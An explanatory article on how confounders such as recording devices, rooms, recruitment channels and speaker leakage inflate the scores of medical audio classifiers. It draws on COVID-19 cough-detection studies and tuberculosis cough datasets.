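# Confounded Acoustic Cues in Medical and Safety-Critical Audio Classifiers

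## What is a confounded acoustic cue, and how does a classifier come to rely on one?

An audio classifier is a program that assigns sound recordings to categories. Some classifiers identify birds or music genres. Others are used for health and safety, such as screening for tuberculosis from a cough, for Parkinson's disease or depression from speech, or for faults from the noise of a running machine. To train a classifier, developers collect recordings whose correct categories, called labels, they already know. An algorithm then adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

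That procedure does not specify which part of the sound the classifier should use. A recording of a cough also carries traces of the microphone, the room and the person coughing. If one of those traces is associated with the label in the training data, using it lowers the training error, just as using a sign of disease would. A *confounder* is a factor other than the condition of interest that is associated with the label in the data and detectable in the recording. The trace it leaves in the sound is a *confounded acoustic cue*. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that predicts the label through a confounder and fails when the association between the confounder and the label changes.

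### From waveform to score

A recorder measures the voltage from a microphone thousands of times a second and stores the results as a list of numbers called a waveform. In *The "Horse" Inside*, a study of a music classifier, Sturm (2016) notes that ten seconds of sound at 22,050 measurements a second makes 220,500 numbers. He divides such a system into a feature extractor, which turns the waveform into a more manageable description, and a classifier in the narrow sense, which turns that description into a label.

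Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, built three systems that cover most of the designs in use. The oldest computes 6,373 hand-designed features, such as how often the waveform crosses zero, and fits a flat boundary between the two classes. Another cuts the sound into 10-millisecond frames and measures the energy in 64 frequency bands in each frame. Ninety-six frames side by side form a spectrogram, a picture of about one second of sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other. A neural network of the kind used to classify photographs then classifies the spectrogram.

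Their third system learns its own features, so no engineer chooses what they represent. The researchers first train it on more than two million unlabelled clips, then fine-tune it on the labelled cough recordings. In the first stage, the algorithm hides patches of each spectrogram, and the network learns to fill them in. Speech models such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT learn from related tasks, where wav2vec 2.0 picks out the true content of a hidden stretch of audio from decoys and HuBERT predicts a code for it.

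Each of these systems outputs a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the answer is "ill" or "faulty". *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the classifier calls ill. *Specificity* is the share of people without it whom the classifier calls healthy. *ROC-AUC* needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every score rises by the same amount, even if that puts everyone over the threshold.

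### What else the recording holds

Sound reaches a microphone directly and also by way of the walls, and the microphone and its electronics then reshape it. To a fair approximation

y = (s ∗ r + n) ∗ d

where y is the recording, s the cough or voice, r the room's response to a single sharp click, n the background noise and d the device's response to such a click. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which adds up delayed and scaled copies of a sound. The classifier receives only y.

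The device term alone can be enough to identify a phone. In *POLIPHONE*, Salvi, Leonzio and colleagues (2024) played the same speech, music and environmental sounds to 20 smartphones in a room built to suppress echoes, then trained a network to identify the phone model from clean speech. The network was right almost every time on recordings sampled 44,100 times a second, even after the researchers removed differences in loudness. At 16,000 samples a second, a common rate in health research, recordings lose everything above 8 kHz, but accuracy still reached 92%, compared with 5% for guessing. Some of the differences between phones were crude. Two phones discarded all sound above 8 kHz, and one appeared to write zeros whenever it detected no speech.

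Pretrained audio models also encode some information about the room. In *Probing Spatial Structure in Pretrained Audio Representations*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) froze a range of pretrained models and trained a linear classifier on the features of each. In simulated scenes, the classifiers partly recovered reverberation time, room volume and room shape, and a single-channel model performed competitively on all three. Every model encoded more information about the sound source than about the room. In *Evaluation of Deep Audio Representations for Hearables*, Gröger, Baumann and colleagues (2025) likewise found that BEATs, a general-purpose model, encodes the level of background noise and some features of reverberation, though it was not trained to.

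Recordings also carry information about the speaker's identity, even when they contain no words. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Speaker Recognition with Cough, Laugh and "Wei"*, tried to verify identity from coughs, laughs and a short Chinese "hello", each lasting 0.2 to 1 second. They reached an equal error rate of 10–14%, the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. Zhao, Gao and Singh (2017), in *Speaker identification from the sound of the human breath*, reported accurate recognition from the breaths people take between phrases.

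### When the room predicts the disease

Suppose a study records 80% of its patients in a clinic and 20% at home, but records 20% of its controls (people without the disease) in the clinic and 80% at home. A model could use only the sound of the room to label every clinic recording as ill and every home recording as healthy. It would correctly classify 80% of the patients (its sensitivity) and 80% of the controls (its specificity) without detecting any sign of the disease. If a hospital then recorded everyone in the clinic, the model would label them all as ill.

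More generally, if the study records a fraction *a* of patients and a fraction *b* of controls in the clinic, the room-only model has a sensitivity of *a*, a specificity of 1 − *b*, and a ROC-AUC of (1 + *a* − *b*)/2, counting ties as half.

| Where the test recordings come from | Sensitivity | Specificity | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of patients and 20% of controls in the clinic | 80% | 80% | 0.80 |
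| Everyone in the clinic | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Everyone at home | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Half of each group in the clinic | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 20% of patients and 80% of controls in the clinic | 20% | 20% | 0.20 |

Real models usually use both confounded and genuine cues, which makes the problem harder to detect. Suppose the cough also carries a weak but true sign of the disease, present in 65% of patients and 35% of controls regardless of the room, and the study has equal numbers of each group. A clinic recording multiplies the odds of illness by four (0.8/0.2), while the true sign multiplies them by less than two (0.65/0.35). The room is therefore the stronger evidence when the two cues disagree, so the most accurate yes-or-no rule on these data ignores the disease sign completely. A model that ranks people by both cues has a ROC-AUC of about 0.85. If everyone is recorded in the clinic,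 its ROC-AUC falls to 0.65, and at the old threshold it classifies everyone as ill.

So even a well-built classifier can rely on the room. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trace the problem partly to the training objective, which rewards any feature that separates the classes in the training data. One of their examples closely resembles the clinic example. A network trained to find pneumonia on chest X-rays had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the image, and based much of its prediction on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

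### The horse

High accuracy obtained from unintended cues is called the *Clever Hans effect*, after a horse in early 1900s Germany that seemed to read, count and do sums, tapping out his answers with a hoof. A commission investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. In *Clever Hans* (English edition 1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing the horse under different conditions. When Pfungst held up cards with numbers on them, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials if the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 trials if nobody present knew it. With large blinders on, Hans answered 89% of questions correctly if he could see the questioner and 6% if he could not. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made unknowingly when the taps reached the right number.

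When someone audits a classifier, a control that removes only part of a cue can produce evidence for the wrong conclusion. This happened in an earlier test of the horse Hans, which used smaller blinders. Pfungst often could not tell whether Hans had peeked, and Hans got 72% of those doubtful trials right. His owner counted them as trials in which the horse could not see. Counted that way, Hans answered more than half the questions correctly without being able to see, so he appeared not to need his eyes.

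Sturm applied the idea to audio, calling a system a "horse" if it appears to solve a problem but does not. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) used the full name for an effect in a medical speech dataset, where the diagnosis could be predicted from the silences.

### Three routes into the data

False cues come from recording conditions, recruitment, or leakage of identity between training and test data. *Why ML-based cough models do not generalize* (Zhang, Teijeiro and colleagues, 2026) lists all three among the known pitfalls of cough research. These three problems need different remedies.

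**Recording conditions** are the device, microphone position, room, background noise, gain (the amplification setting), compression and protocol. They can differ between groups without anyone planning it, as in the clinic-and-home example. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (2026) notes that recruiting people with COPD, a chronic lung disease, through clinical pathways and controls through other channels can by itself introduce different devices and settings, and that balancing the groups by age or sex does not remove these differences. A machine monitor would have the same problem if engineers recorded healthy pumps on a test bench and failing ones on the factory floor.

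**Recruitment bias** is a link between the label and other traits that arises from how participants were recruited. It can occur even when every recording comes from the same phone in the same room. Many of the volunteers in Coppock and colleagues' COVID-19 data came through a national testing service, where most people took a test because they had symptoms. Others came from a random-sample survey, which brought in a higher proportion of uninfected people. The correlation between infection and having any symptoms was 0.66 among those who enrolled, while the researchers estimated it at 0.15 in a general population with 2% infected.

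Infection and symptoms both affect who enrols, so the two are more strongly correlated among enrolled people than the disease alone would make them. Age, sex and symptoms of unrelated illnesses can become correlated with the label in the same way, and each can be audible in a voice or cough.

**Leakage.** *Data leakage* is information shared between training and test data that will not be available in use. It usually occurs when recordings of the same person appear in both the training set and the test set. A model that recognises the voice can repeat the label it learned for that person. If it did this perfectly and had learned nothing else, it would score 100% on those test recordings but do no better than guessing on a stranger. Unlike the other two routes, leakage needs no imbalance between patients and controls. The developer creates it by dividing the data carelessly, and can remove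 it with a *group-wise split*, which keeps all recordings of one person, machine or part in the same set.

### Why a random held-out test set detects none of them

Developers normally train a model on a random portion of their data and report its score on the rest, the held-out set. This guards against a model that has memorised individual recordings without learning a general rule, but not against one that relies on shortcuts, because a random split gives both portions the same confounders in the same proportions. In the clinic example, the held-out set also contains about 80% of its patients and 20% of its controls from the clinic, so the room-only model again scores about 80%. Using ten times as many recordings would only make the estimate of that score more precise.

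Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy task, in which a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In their training set, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. All three work equally well on a held-out set from the same source. Their network had learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the objects.

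Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, ran the experiment with real sound. They trained classifiers to distinguish five kinds of sound, and in some training sets one of the five always occurred with another sound: applause with laughter, birds with wind, cars with a man speaking, liquids with a woman speaking, or dogs with a clock. On held-out clips from its own collection, the liquid classifier had a recall of 0.85, averaged over the target sound and everything else. This was slightly above the 0.83 of a classifier trained and tested without the voices. On clips with liquid but no woman speaking, its score dropped to 0.58. The applause, bird and car classifiers also scored lower without their accompanying sounds. The dog classifier did not, so a classifier does not always come to rely on a sound that accompanies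 its target in the training data.

A shortcut may not explain all of a drop in performance. In the same experiment, the bird classifier scored 0.18 lower on clips without wind, but a classifier that had never trained on windy bird clips also scored 0.08 lower on those clips. The windy clips were therefore probably easier to begin with, and roughly half the loss may have nothing to do with a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recommends comparing a model's performance across shifted versions of its data to find shortcuts, and treats them as one potential source of any decline. Performance can also fall because a noisier microphone hides a genuine sign of disease.

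A group-wise split deals with leakage but not with the other two routes. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) split their data by speaker in all their experiments. They could still use the stretches in which nobody spoke to tell where recordings in a stuttering collection had been made. Their F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, reached as high as 0.89 out of 1.

### Confounded cues and legitimate indirect ones

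Almost all audio classifiers detect a disease indirectly, through its effects. A growth on the vocal folds, for example, makes the voice hoarse, and the microphone records the hoarseness, which is a legitimate cue. Coppock and colleagues use causation to separate legitimate cues from confounded ones, arguing that a sound the disease causes is more likely to carry over to other places and populations than one that merely accompanies it. One way to apply this criterion is to imagine that the person's disease changes while the room, the device and the route into the study stay the same, in which case the hoarseness would change but the hum of the clinic would not.

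A legitimate cue can still be a poor one. Colds also cause hoarseness, so a classifier that depends on it will raise false alarms and be less specific in winter. Coppock and colleagues add that a classifier must also be useful: if it only detects a cough that patients could report themselves, a questionnaire is simpler. Recruitment can also exaggerate how informative a legitimate cue is. COVID-19 does cause coughing, but in a study that enrols people because they cough, coughing will seem more informative about infection than it is elsewhere.

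Some acoustic features can be either a sign of disease or a confound, depending on how the recording was made. Parkinson's disease commonly affects the loudness of speech, so a low level can be a real sign. Jouaiti and Ma point out that loudness features also vary with microphone placement, gain and the speaker's distance from the microphone. A patient who speaks softly and a healthy person who sits further away can produce the same loudness reading, and distinguishing them requires a calibrated level or a record of where the speaker sat.

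## Could a cough recording detect COVID-19?

In spring 2020, swab tests for COVID-19 were in short supply, and several research groups began collecting coughs over the internet, hoping to build a free test that anyone could take by coughing into a phone. Some soon reported near-perfect accuracy. A classifier in a much larger British study later scored high too, but it lost about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing when researchers compared people with the same symptoms.

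### The early claims

*COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis Using Only Cough Recordings* (Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana, 2020), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported some of the highest scores. The researchers collected coughs through a website. They selected all 2,660 participants who reported having COVID-19 and an equal number of others at random, then trained a neural network on 80% of these people and tested it on the rest. Among participants who had taken an official test, the network's sensitivity was 98.5% and its specificity was 94.2%. Among people without symptoms, it flagged every infected person and wrongly flagged 16.8% of the uninfected. MIT's news article *Artificial intelligence model detects asymptomatic Covid-19 infections through cellphone-recorded coughs* described plans for an app that people would use every day, if regulators approved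 it.

The study design could have let in confounders in several ways. Participants reported their own infection status, some based only on a doctor's opinion or their own guess. Laguarta and colleagues drew the uninfected group at random, without matching it to the infected group by symptoms, country or language. They had first trained one part of the network to tell English speakers from Spanish speakers by their coughs, which it did with 86% accuracy. They found this part the most useful of their three pretrained components for detecting COVID-19 and took that as evidence of changes in the lungs and airways. But if infected participants came more often from one language group, the same features could have raised the score without any sign of disease. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the recordings are not public.

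Many other groups reported good results. Ghrabli, Elgendi and Menon (2022), in *Challenges and Opportunities of Deep Learning for Cough-Based COVID-19 Diagnosis*, found accuracies from 73.1% to 98.5% on datasets of 16 to more than 30,000 samples. Coppock and colleagues counted 93 papers by July 2022 that reported evidence for detecting COVID-19 from audio. Of these, 75 reported a ROC-AUC or F1 score above 0.75, and 44 reported performance above 0.90. One F1 score of 0.93 came from a dataset of 91 participants, 14 of whom were infected.

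### How to inflate a score

In *Sounds of COVID-19*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2022) tested how much of this performance could come from careless study design. Their phone app had collected coughs, breathing and speech from more than 36,000 people. They selected 2,478 English speakers with a reported test result, kept each person's recordings within a single data split, and balanced age and gender in the training data. Their network then had a ROC-AUC of 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77).

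Next they introduced faults on purpose, and the score rose as high as 0.90 in some set-ups. When they split the data by recording instead of by person, the network did better on people whose other recordings it had trained on. In another version, they made 85% of the uninfected participants female, against 44% of the infected. Among women, the network then had a specificity of 0.93 but a sensitivity of only 0.23, so it labelled most women uninfected whether or not they had the virus. In a third, they over-represented Italian speakers among the infected, and the network labelled nearly every uninfected Italian speaker as infected. This language bias affected the speech recordings more than the coughs.

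Even the 0.71 may partly reflect symptoms rather than infection, because symptoms remained unbalanced: 84% of the infected participants had them, against 49% of the uninfected. A classifier that detected only whether a person had symptoms would score (1 + 0.84 − 0.49)/2, or about 0.68, by the formula for the room-only model. Han and colleagues found some evidence that the network detected more than symptoms. When they scored people with and without symptoms separately, it exceeded 0.66 in both groups. But few of the infected people in the test set lacked symptoms, and the interval for sensitivity among them ran from 0.25 to 0.76.

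A public competition in 2021 revealed an unintended confounder. The ComParE challenges asked teams to predict infection from coughs and speech in the same Cambridge collection. *A summary of the ComParE COVID-19 challenges* (Coppock, Akman and colleagues, 2023) reports 19 teams' results as unweighted average recall, the mean of sensitivity and specificity. The best cough system reached 75.9%, two percentage points above the organisers' baseline. No team beat the speech baseline of 72.1%.

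After the competition, the organisers found that every recording with a sampling rate below 12 kHz (30 in the cough data and 37 in the speech data) came from an infected person. Early in the collection, the survey's label for a negative result could also mean "not tested", so the organisers used no negative recordings from that period. The early software also accepted low sampling rates, which a later version refused. These recordings contain nothing above 6 kHz, which is easy to detect in a spectrogram, and most teams' systems labelled all of them as positive. When the organisers removed them from the test set, the cough baseline fell from 73.8% to 68.6% and the speech baseline from 72.1% to 70.9%. Season still confounded the remaining scores, because all the negative recordings dated from the summer of 2020, when flu was rare. Respiratory symptoms therefore pointed to COVID-19 more strongly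 in these data than they would in winter.

If the early classifiers had detected a sound that COVID-19 produces, they should have worked on other collections of coughs. Akman, Coppock and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the COVID-19 Identification ResNet (CIdeR)*, trained the same network on three cough datasets and tested each version on all three. Two of the datasets were DiCOVA, from another competition that used recordings from the Indian project Coswara, and COUGHVID, which was crowdsourced.

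| Tested on | ROC-AUC if trained on DiCOVA | ROC-AUC if trained on ComParE | ROC-AUC if trained on COUGHVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiCOVA | 0.799 | 0.512 | 0.395 |
| ComParE | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.518 |
| COUGHVID | 0.464 | 0.552 | 0.566 |

When tested on datasets it wasn't trained on, the network did little better than guessing, and sometimes worse. The COUGHVID results are weak evidence either way, because experts labeled the recordings without a laboratory test and the network barely learned the task on that dataset. The drop in performance between DiCOVA and ComParE is harder to dismiss. It could come from confounders that exist in only one dataset, from differences in recording conditions that hide a real cue, or from both.

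### The UK study

The UK government's health agency set out to collect enough data to separate these explanations. *A large-scale and PCR-referenced vocal audio dataset for COVID-19* describes how the agency recruited volunteers in England from March 2021 to March 2022 through Test and Trace, the national testing service, and REACT-1, a survey of a random sample of people on the National Health Service's patient register. The Alpha and Delta variants dominated during this period, followed by early forms of Omicron.

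Each volunteer read out the sentence "I love nothing more than an afternoon cream tea", breathed out sharply three times, coughed once, and then coughed three times in a row. Coppock and colleagues linked the recordings to results from PCR tests, which detect the virus's genetic material. After quality checks, they had 67,842 participants, of whom 23,514 had tested positive. They fixed their analysis plan in advance, including the division into training and test sets, which limited their freedom to pick the comparison with the most striking result.

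The researchers prepared several test sets, each removing a different source of false confidence. The random set, like those in earlier work, used different people from the training set. The "standard" set held out particular regions, ethnic groups and first languages. A later set contained only people who joined after 29 November 2021. In the matched set, infected and uninfected people had the same mix of ages, genders, symptoms and recruitment channels. The table gives the ROC-AUC of their strongest type of network, which was pretrained on spectrograms with patches hidden.

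| Sound | Random | Standard | Later participants | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentence | 0.846 | 0.800 | 0.818 | 0.619 |
| Three coughs | 0.809 | 0.750 | 0.781 | 0.577 |
| One cough | 0.790 | 0.742 | 0.768 | 0.561 |
| Exhalations | 0.750 | 0.701 | 0.725 | 0.581 |

The study's headline figures, 0.846 and 0.619, therefore belong to speech. A single cough scored 0.561 on the matched set, not far above guessing.

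In the middle columns, testing on new regions, new language groups and a later period lowered the scores only slightly. People had still entered the study in the same way, so the network could still use the link between symptoms and infection. An audit that tests a classifier on new data can therefore miss a confounder that is also present in that data.

### How enrolment tied symptoms to infection

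Recruitment made the real link between COVID-19 and its symptoms look stronger than it is. In Coppock and colleagues' causal diagram, infection affects symptoms, and infection, symptoms, and factors such as age and gender all affect enrolment. This makes enrolment a *collider*, a variable with two or more direct causes. Studying only people who enrolled holds the collider fixed, which creates an association among its causes on top of any causal link.

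Participants without symptoms probably came through the random survey, where few people were infected, so the absence of symptoms suggests a negative test. Participants with symptoms were more likely to have come through Test and Trace, where infection was common. Infected people who felt well seldom took a test, so few of them could join.

| Group | Infected people with symptoms | Uninfected people with symptoms | Correlation of symptoms with infection | ROC-AUC of one yes/no question about symptoms |
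|---|---|---|---|---|
| General population, 2% infected | 65% | 20% | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Everyone enrolled | 96% | 27% | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Matched test set | 93% | 93% | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The correlation rises from 0.15 to 0.66 partly because infection was more common in the study, where about 35% of participants were infected, compared with 2% in the illustrative general population. A correlation between two yes/no variables depends on how common each one is. With 35% infected and the symptom rates unchanged at 65% and 20%, the correlation would already be about 0.45. Selection by symptoms accounts for the rest of the rise. ROC-AUC does not depend on how common infection is, so its rise from 0.73 to 0.85 measures the effect of selection more cleanly.

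That 0.85 equals the best audio score on the random test set, so a network that could detect only whether a speaker had symptoms would have done as well. This does not prove that the network worked that way. But when Coppock and colleagues plotted its internal representations, recordings in the standard test set clustered by infection, and those clusters largely corresponded to whether the person reported a cough. In the matched set, the recordings still clustered by cough but no longer by infection.

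The recruitment channel predicted infection even better than symptoms did. In *Correspondence Is Not Transfer*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that it did so with a ROC-AUC of 0.997 in the standard training set. Since there were two channels, nearly all the infected participants in that set came through one and nearly all the uninfected through the other. A classifier could therefore have used any audible difference between the channels as a shortcut, though the figure does not show that any classifier did.

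### Matching people by symptoms

To break these links, Coppock and colleagues sorted participants into groups that shared a recruitment channel, a ten-year age band, a gender and the same answers to six yes/no questions. The questions covered cough, sore throat, asthma, shortness of breath, a runny or blocked nose, and whether the person had any symptoms. Within each group, they kept equal numbers of infected and uninfected people, choosing at random from whichever side had more. For example, a group with 40 infected and 12 uninfected members would contribute 12 of each. The resulting test set had 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, and none of the matched factors, alone or together, predicted infection within it.

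To test whether the network had missed a true sign of COVID-19 because symptoms were easier to learn, the researchers also trained it on matched data, in which symptoms did not help predict infection. Its score for speech rose only from 0.619 to 0.635 on the matched test set, and fell from 0.621 to 0.604 on matched participants from the later period. The matched training set held 5,198 people, about a fifth as many as the standard one, so the network might still have needed more examples to learn a faint sign.

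Confidence estimates also became less reliable on the matched set. Another of their networks produced an uncertainty estimate with each answer. On the random test set, keeping only the fifth of speech recordings with the lowest uncertainty raised accuracy from 77% to 93%. On the matched set, accuracy did not improve in this way. A developer who used only the random set would have wrongly concluded that the uncertainty estimates could identify the network's less reliable answers.

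The matched set gives little information about detecting infection in people without symptoms, which the MIT model was meant to do. Only 7% of the people in the set reported no symptoms, and about 63 of them were infected.

### Against a questionnaire

Coppock and colleagues assembled another test set to imitate the general public, because a matched set does not resemble any population that a health service would screen. In the new set, 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms, both groups had the same spread of ages, and there were equal numbers of men and women. They compared the audio network with a simple statistical model that used only symptoms and personal details such as age, gender and smoking, and with a third model that used the same information plus the network's score.

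| Information used | ROC-AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 0.733 | 0.717–0.748 |
| Symptoms and personal details | 0.757 | 0.743–0.771 |
| Both | 0.787 | 0.772–0.801 |

The questionnaire slightly outperformed the recording, which did about as well as the single yes/no question in the earlier table, which scores 0.73 in such a population. Adding audio to the questionnaire raised its score by 0.03, a gain very unlikely to be due to chance. It is still unclear what produced the gain. The researchers balanced symptoms, age and gender in their sampling but do not list recruitment channel among the balanced factors, so some of the gain could come from differences between the channels.

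They repeated the comparison on Han and colleagues' data, retraining their network from scratch on those recordings. In a simulated general population, the questionnaire scored 0.79 and the audio network scored 0.68 on coughs. On the original test set of 200 people, the questionnaire scored 0.81, the retrained network 0.68, and Han and colleagues' own network 0.66. The questionnaire again outperformed the audio network in a second study with different recruitment, but this comparison did not test whether the network trained on British recordings would work elsewhere.

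A difference in ROC-AUC does not say whether a test is worth using. For that, the British team calculated *expected utility*, the average benefit per person tested:

EU = π[(u₁₁ − u₀₁) × sensitivity + u₀₁] + (1 − π)[(u₀₀ − u₁₀) × specificity + u₁₀]

Here π is the share of people infected, and each u is the value of one outcome. The first subscript is the classifier's answer and the second is the truth, with 1 for infected and 0 for uninfected. They measured value in infections prevented. A true positive is worth R − ε, where R is the number of people the patient would otherwise infect and ε is the cost of isolating one person. A false positive costs ε, and a true negative is worth nothing. A false negative costs δ, the extra infections that false reassurance causes. If δ is zero, the formula becomes

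EU = π(R − ε) × sensitivity − (1 − π)ε × (1 − specificity)

The yes/no symptoms question has a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 80%. In a population with 2% infected and R = 1, if isolating one person does as much harm as 0.02 infections, the question has a net benefit equal to preventing about 9 infections per 1,000 people. If isolating one person does as much harm as 0.2 infections, the question does net harm equal to about 29 infections per 1,000 people, and isolating nobody would be better. The harm assigned to isolation makes such a large difference because 98% of the people are uninfected and a fifth of them isolate unnecessarily. Coppock and colleagues compared the questionnaire with and without audio across such settings, and each version did better in some of them.

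### What could explain the remaining 0.62

On the matched set, the network still did better than chance on speech, with an interval of 0.594 to 0.644. Of the 88 largest groups of matched people, 84 had intervals that included 0.62, so the result did not come from a few unusual groups. Something in the recordings differed between infected and uninfected people with the same reported symptoms.

It may have been a true sound of COVID-19 or an unmeasured confounder, such as background noise or an unreported symptom. The British team tried two exploratory methods to tell these apart.

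The first used a deliberately weak classifier. They reduced each recording to a few numbers that described how uninfected people's recordings vary, which should discard most of what is peculiar to infection. To decide how weak the classifier had to be, they tested whether it could tell coughs from laughs, which they assumed was easier than detecting COVID-19. They reasoned that if it couldn't, a confounder must explain any infections it identified correctly. They then removed the people it classified correctly from the matched set, which lowered the main network's unweighted average recall from 0.594 to 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing.

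This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Removing the people one classifier labels correctly tends to lower the score of any similar classifier, even if both use a real sign of disease. As the researchers removed more people, the main network did worse than guessing, which shows how much removal alone can lower the score. The method also depends on the assumption about laughs, but telling a cough from a laugh may require different features from those that detect a hoarse voice.

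In their second method, Coppock and colleagues replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar recording from an uninfected person, which removed any sound specific to COVID-19. A simple classifier's ROC-AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.55, and they attributed the remaining 0.05 above chance to unmeasured confounders. But the closest match to someone hoarse from COVID-19 may be someone hoarse from a cold, so part of that 0.05 could reflect hoarseness, a real effect of COVID-19 that other illnesses also cause. They call the results of both methods inconclusive.

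Participants' knowledge of their test result is another possible confounder. Akman and colleagues suggest that people who know they are infected may sound more fearful, and recommend recording everyone when they are swabbed, before the result arrives. The British study did not require this. It excluded recordings made more than ten days after a result, so some of the recordings it kept could have come from people who already knew their result.

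Because the study matched people on symptoms, 0.62 understates how much COVID-19 alters a recording. The disease causes coughs and sore throats, which change the sound of a voice, and comparing only people with the same symptoms removes that effect. Matching was still right for the study's purpose, because Coppock and colleagues wanted to know whether audio could reveal more than people can report about themselves. They allow for exceptions, such as passive monitoring or people who have a reason to lie about their symptoms. In those cases the unmatched comparison with the general public, where audio scored 0.733, is more relevant.

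Matching may also have removed too little of the difference in symptoms. The questions recorded whether someone had a cough but not how bad it was. If infected people had worse coughs than uninfected people who gave the same answers, the network could still have used that difference. The 0.62 could therefore reflect ordinary symptoms as well as any subtler sign of infection, and these data are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

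### Later work on the same recordings

The agency's public version of the dataset omits the spoken sentences because a voice can identify the speaker. Researchers who use it therefore have only the coughs and exhalations, which had given the lower scores. Two collections of questions and answers about respiratory sounds, *RA-QA* (2026) and *RAMoEA-QA* (2026), now include this version.

High scores have returned as researchers reuse the data. Siam, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RespiraMFM*, combined respiratory sounds with a written description of each person's symptoms and medical history, and reported a ROC-AUC of 0.910 on the UK data. Their test set had 11,121 people, the same number as the standard test set, in which symptoms are not matched. One question about symptoms scores 0.85 among the people enrolled, so the written symptoms alone can account for most of the 0.910. The system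 also scored 0.908 on Coswara without having trained on it. This is a real test on outside data, but Coppock and colleagues had found the same imbalance of symptoms in Coswara, so the written symptoms could explain that score too.

Newer audio models have not reached the early performance on matched data. He and colleagues took three pretrained models, two of them built for health sounds, and trained classifiers on their features. On the 1,814 matched participants, the ROC-AUCs were 0.538, 0.542 and 0.577. The highest score came from a model whose pretraining had included the UK training recordings. The researchers left the pretrained models unchanged, so they may have missed something that full retraining would find. Still, their scores are close to the 0.56 to 0.58 that the original team got from coughs using networks it had trained in full.

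He and colleagues also tested whether a model learns more about the disease if it first learns to match each recording with that person's symptoms, age and sex. For comparison, they paired each recording with the details of a different person with the same infection status and sex. Using the right person's details changed the ROC-AUC by at most 0.013, and all three intervals included zero. They repeated the experiment on Coswara, the Cambridge recordings and a set of tuberculosis coughs, and again found no clear gain or loss in detecting disease.

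## Why do tuberculosis cough models fail on new phones and in new countries?

Tuberculosis (TB) is a bacterial disease, usually of the lungs, that killed an estimated 1.23 million people in 2024. Confirming it usually takes a sputum sample and a laboratory test, which many poor regions cannot offer to everyone who coughs. The World Health Organization wants a cheap triage test, with at least 90% sensitivity and at least 70% specificity, to decide who needs the laboratory test.

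Early studies of phone-based cough analysis used small, private collections and reported ROC-AUCs of around 0.95. Larger collections are now public, so researchers can do external validation, which means testing a finished model on data collected independently of its training data. Models that do fairly well on new people from their own collection often do little better than guessing on people from another. When researchers matched people by symptoms in the COVID-19 recordings, much of the high score disappeared. In the TB recordings, the most likely confounders are the country and the phone.

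### Three public collections

*A dataset of Solicited Cough Sound for Tuberculosis Triage Testing* (Huddart, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) describes CODA, the largest collection. It holds 733,756 coughs from 2,143 adults who had gone to a clinic after coughing for at least two weeks. Staff stood a phone on a tripod 60–90 cm away and asked each person to cough five times, and the Hyfe app kept half a second of each cough. Most of the coughs come from 565 participants who also carried a phone for two weeks. Phone models differed between sites.

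Sharma, Nduba and colleagues (2024), in *TBscreen*, took more care to record both groups alike. They recorded 103 people with TB and 46 people with other causes of cough in the same quiet room in Nairobi for two hours each, using a phone and two microphones simultaneously. Their classifier had a ROC-AUC of 0.79 on spontaneous coughs, but only 0.64 on coughs that people produced on request in the same room and with the same devices. The test on requested coughs included just eight people without TB, but it suggests that changing how a study obtains its coughs can be enough to make a model fail.

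The Centre for Infectious Disease Research in Zambia collected the third set of recordings. A professional audio recorder and three phones simultaneously recorded each participant giving three single coughs and one bout of coughing. When Zhang and colleagues prepared these files, they checked whether the devices' recordings of a session matched and found a few files with the wrong participant's number. These errors could have caused data leakage if they had not been corrected.

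| Collection | Place | Coughs | Devices | Share with TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODA | Clinics in seven countries | On request, plus spontaneous coughs from some people | Phone models that vary by site | 26% (10–44% by country) |
| TBscreen | One room in Nairobi | Mostly spontaneous | One phone and two microphones at once | 69% |
| Zambia | Two clinics used by Zhang and colleagues | On request | Three phones and a recorder at once | About 10% at one clinic and 22% at the other |

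### Eleven models in Peru

The CODA researchers withheld about half of their participants as a test set for a public competition, the CODA TB DREAM Challenge, which is described in *Accelerating cough based algorithms for pulmonary tuberculosis*. The organisers divided the participants at random, so the test set contained new people from the same seven countries. Eleven teams entered models that used only cough sounds, and the winner scored 0.743.

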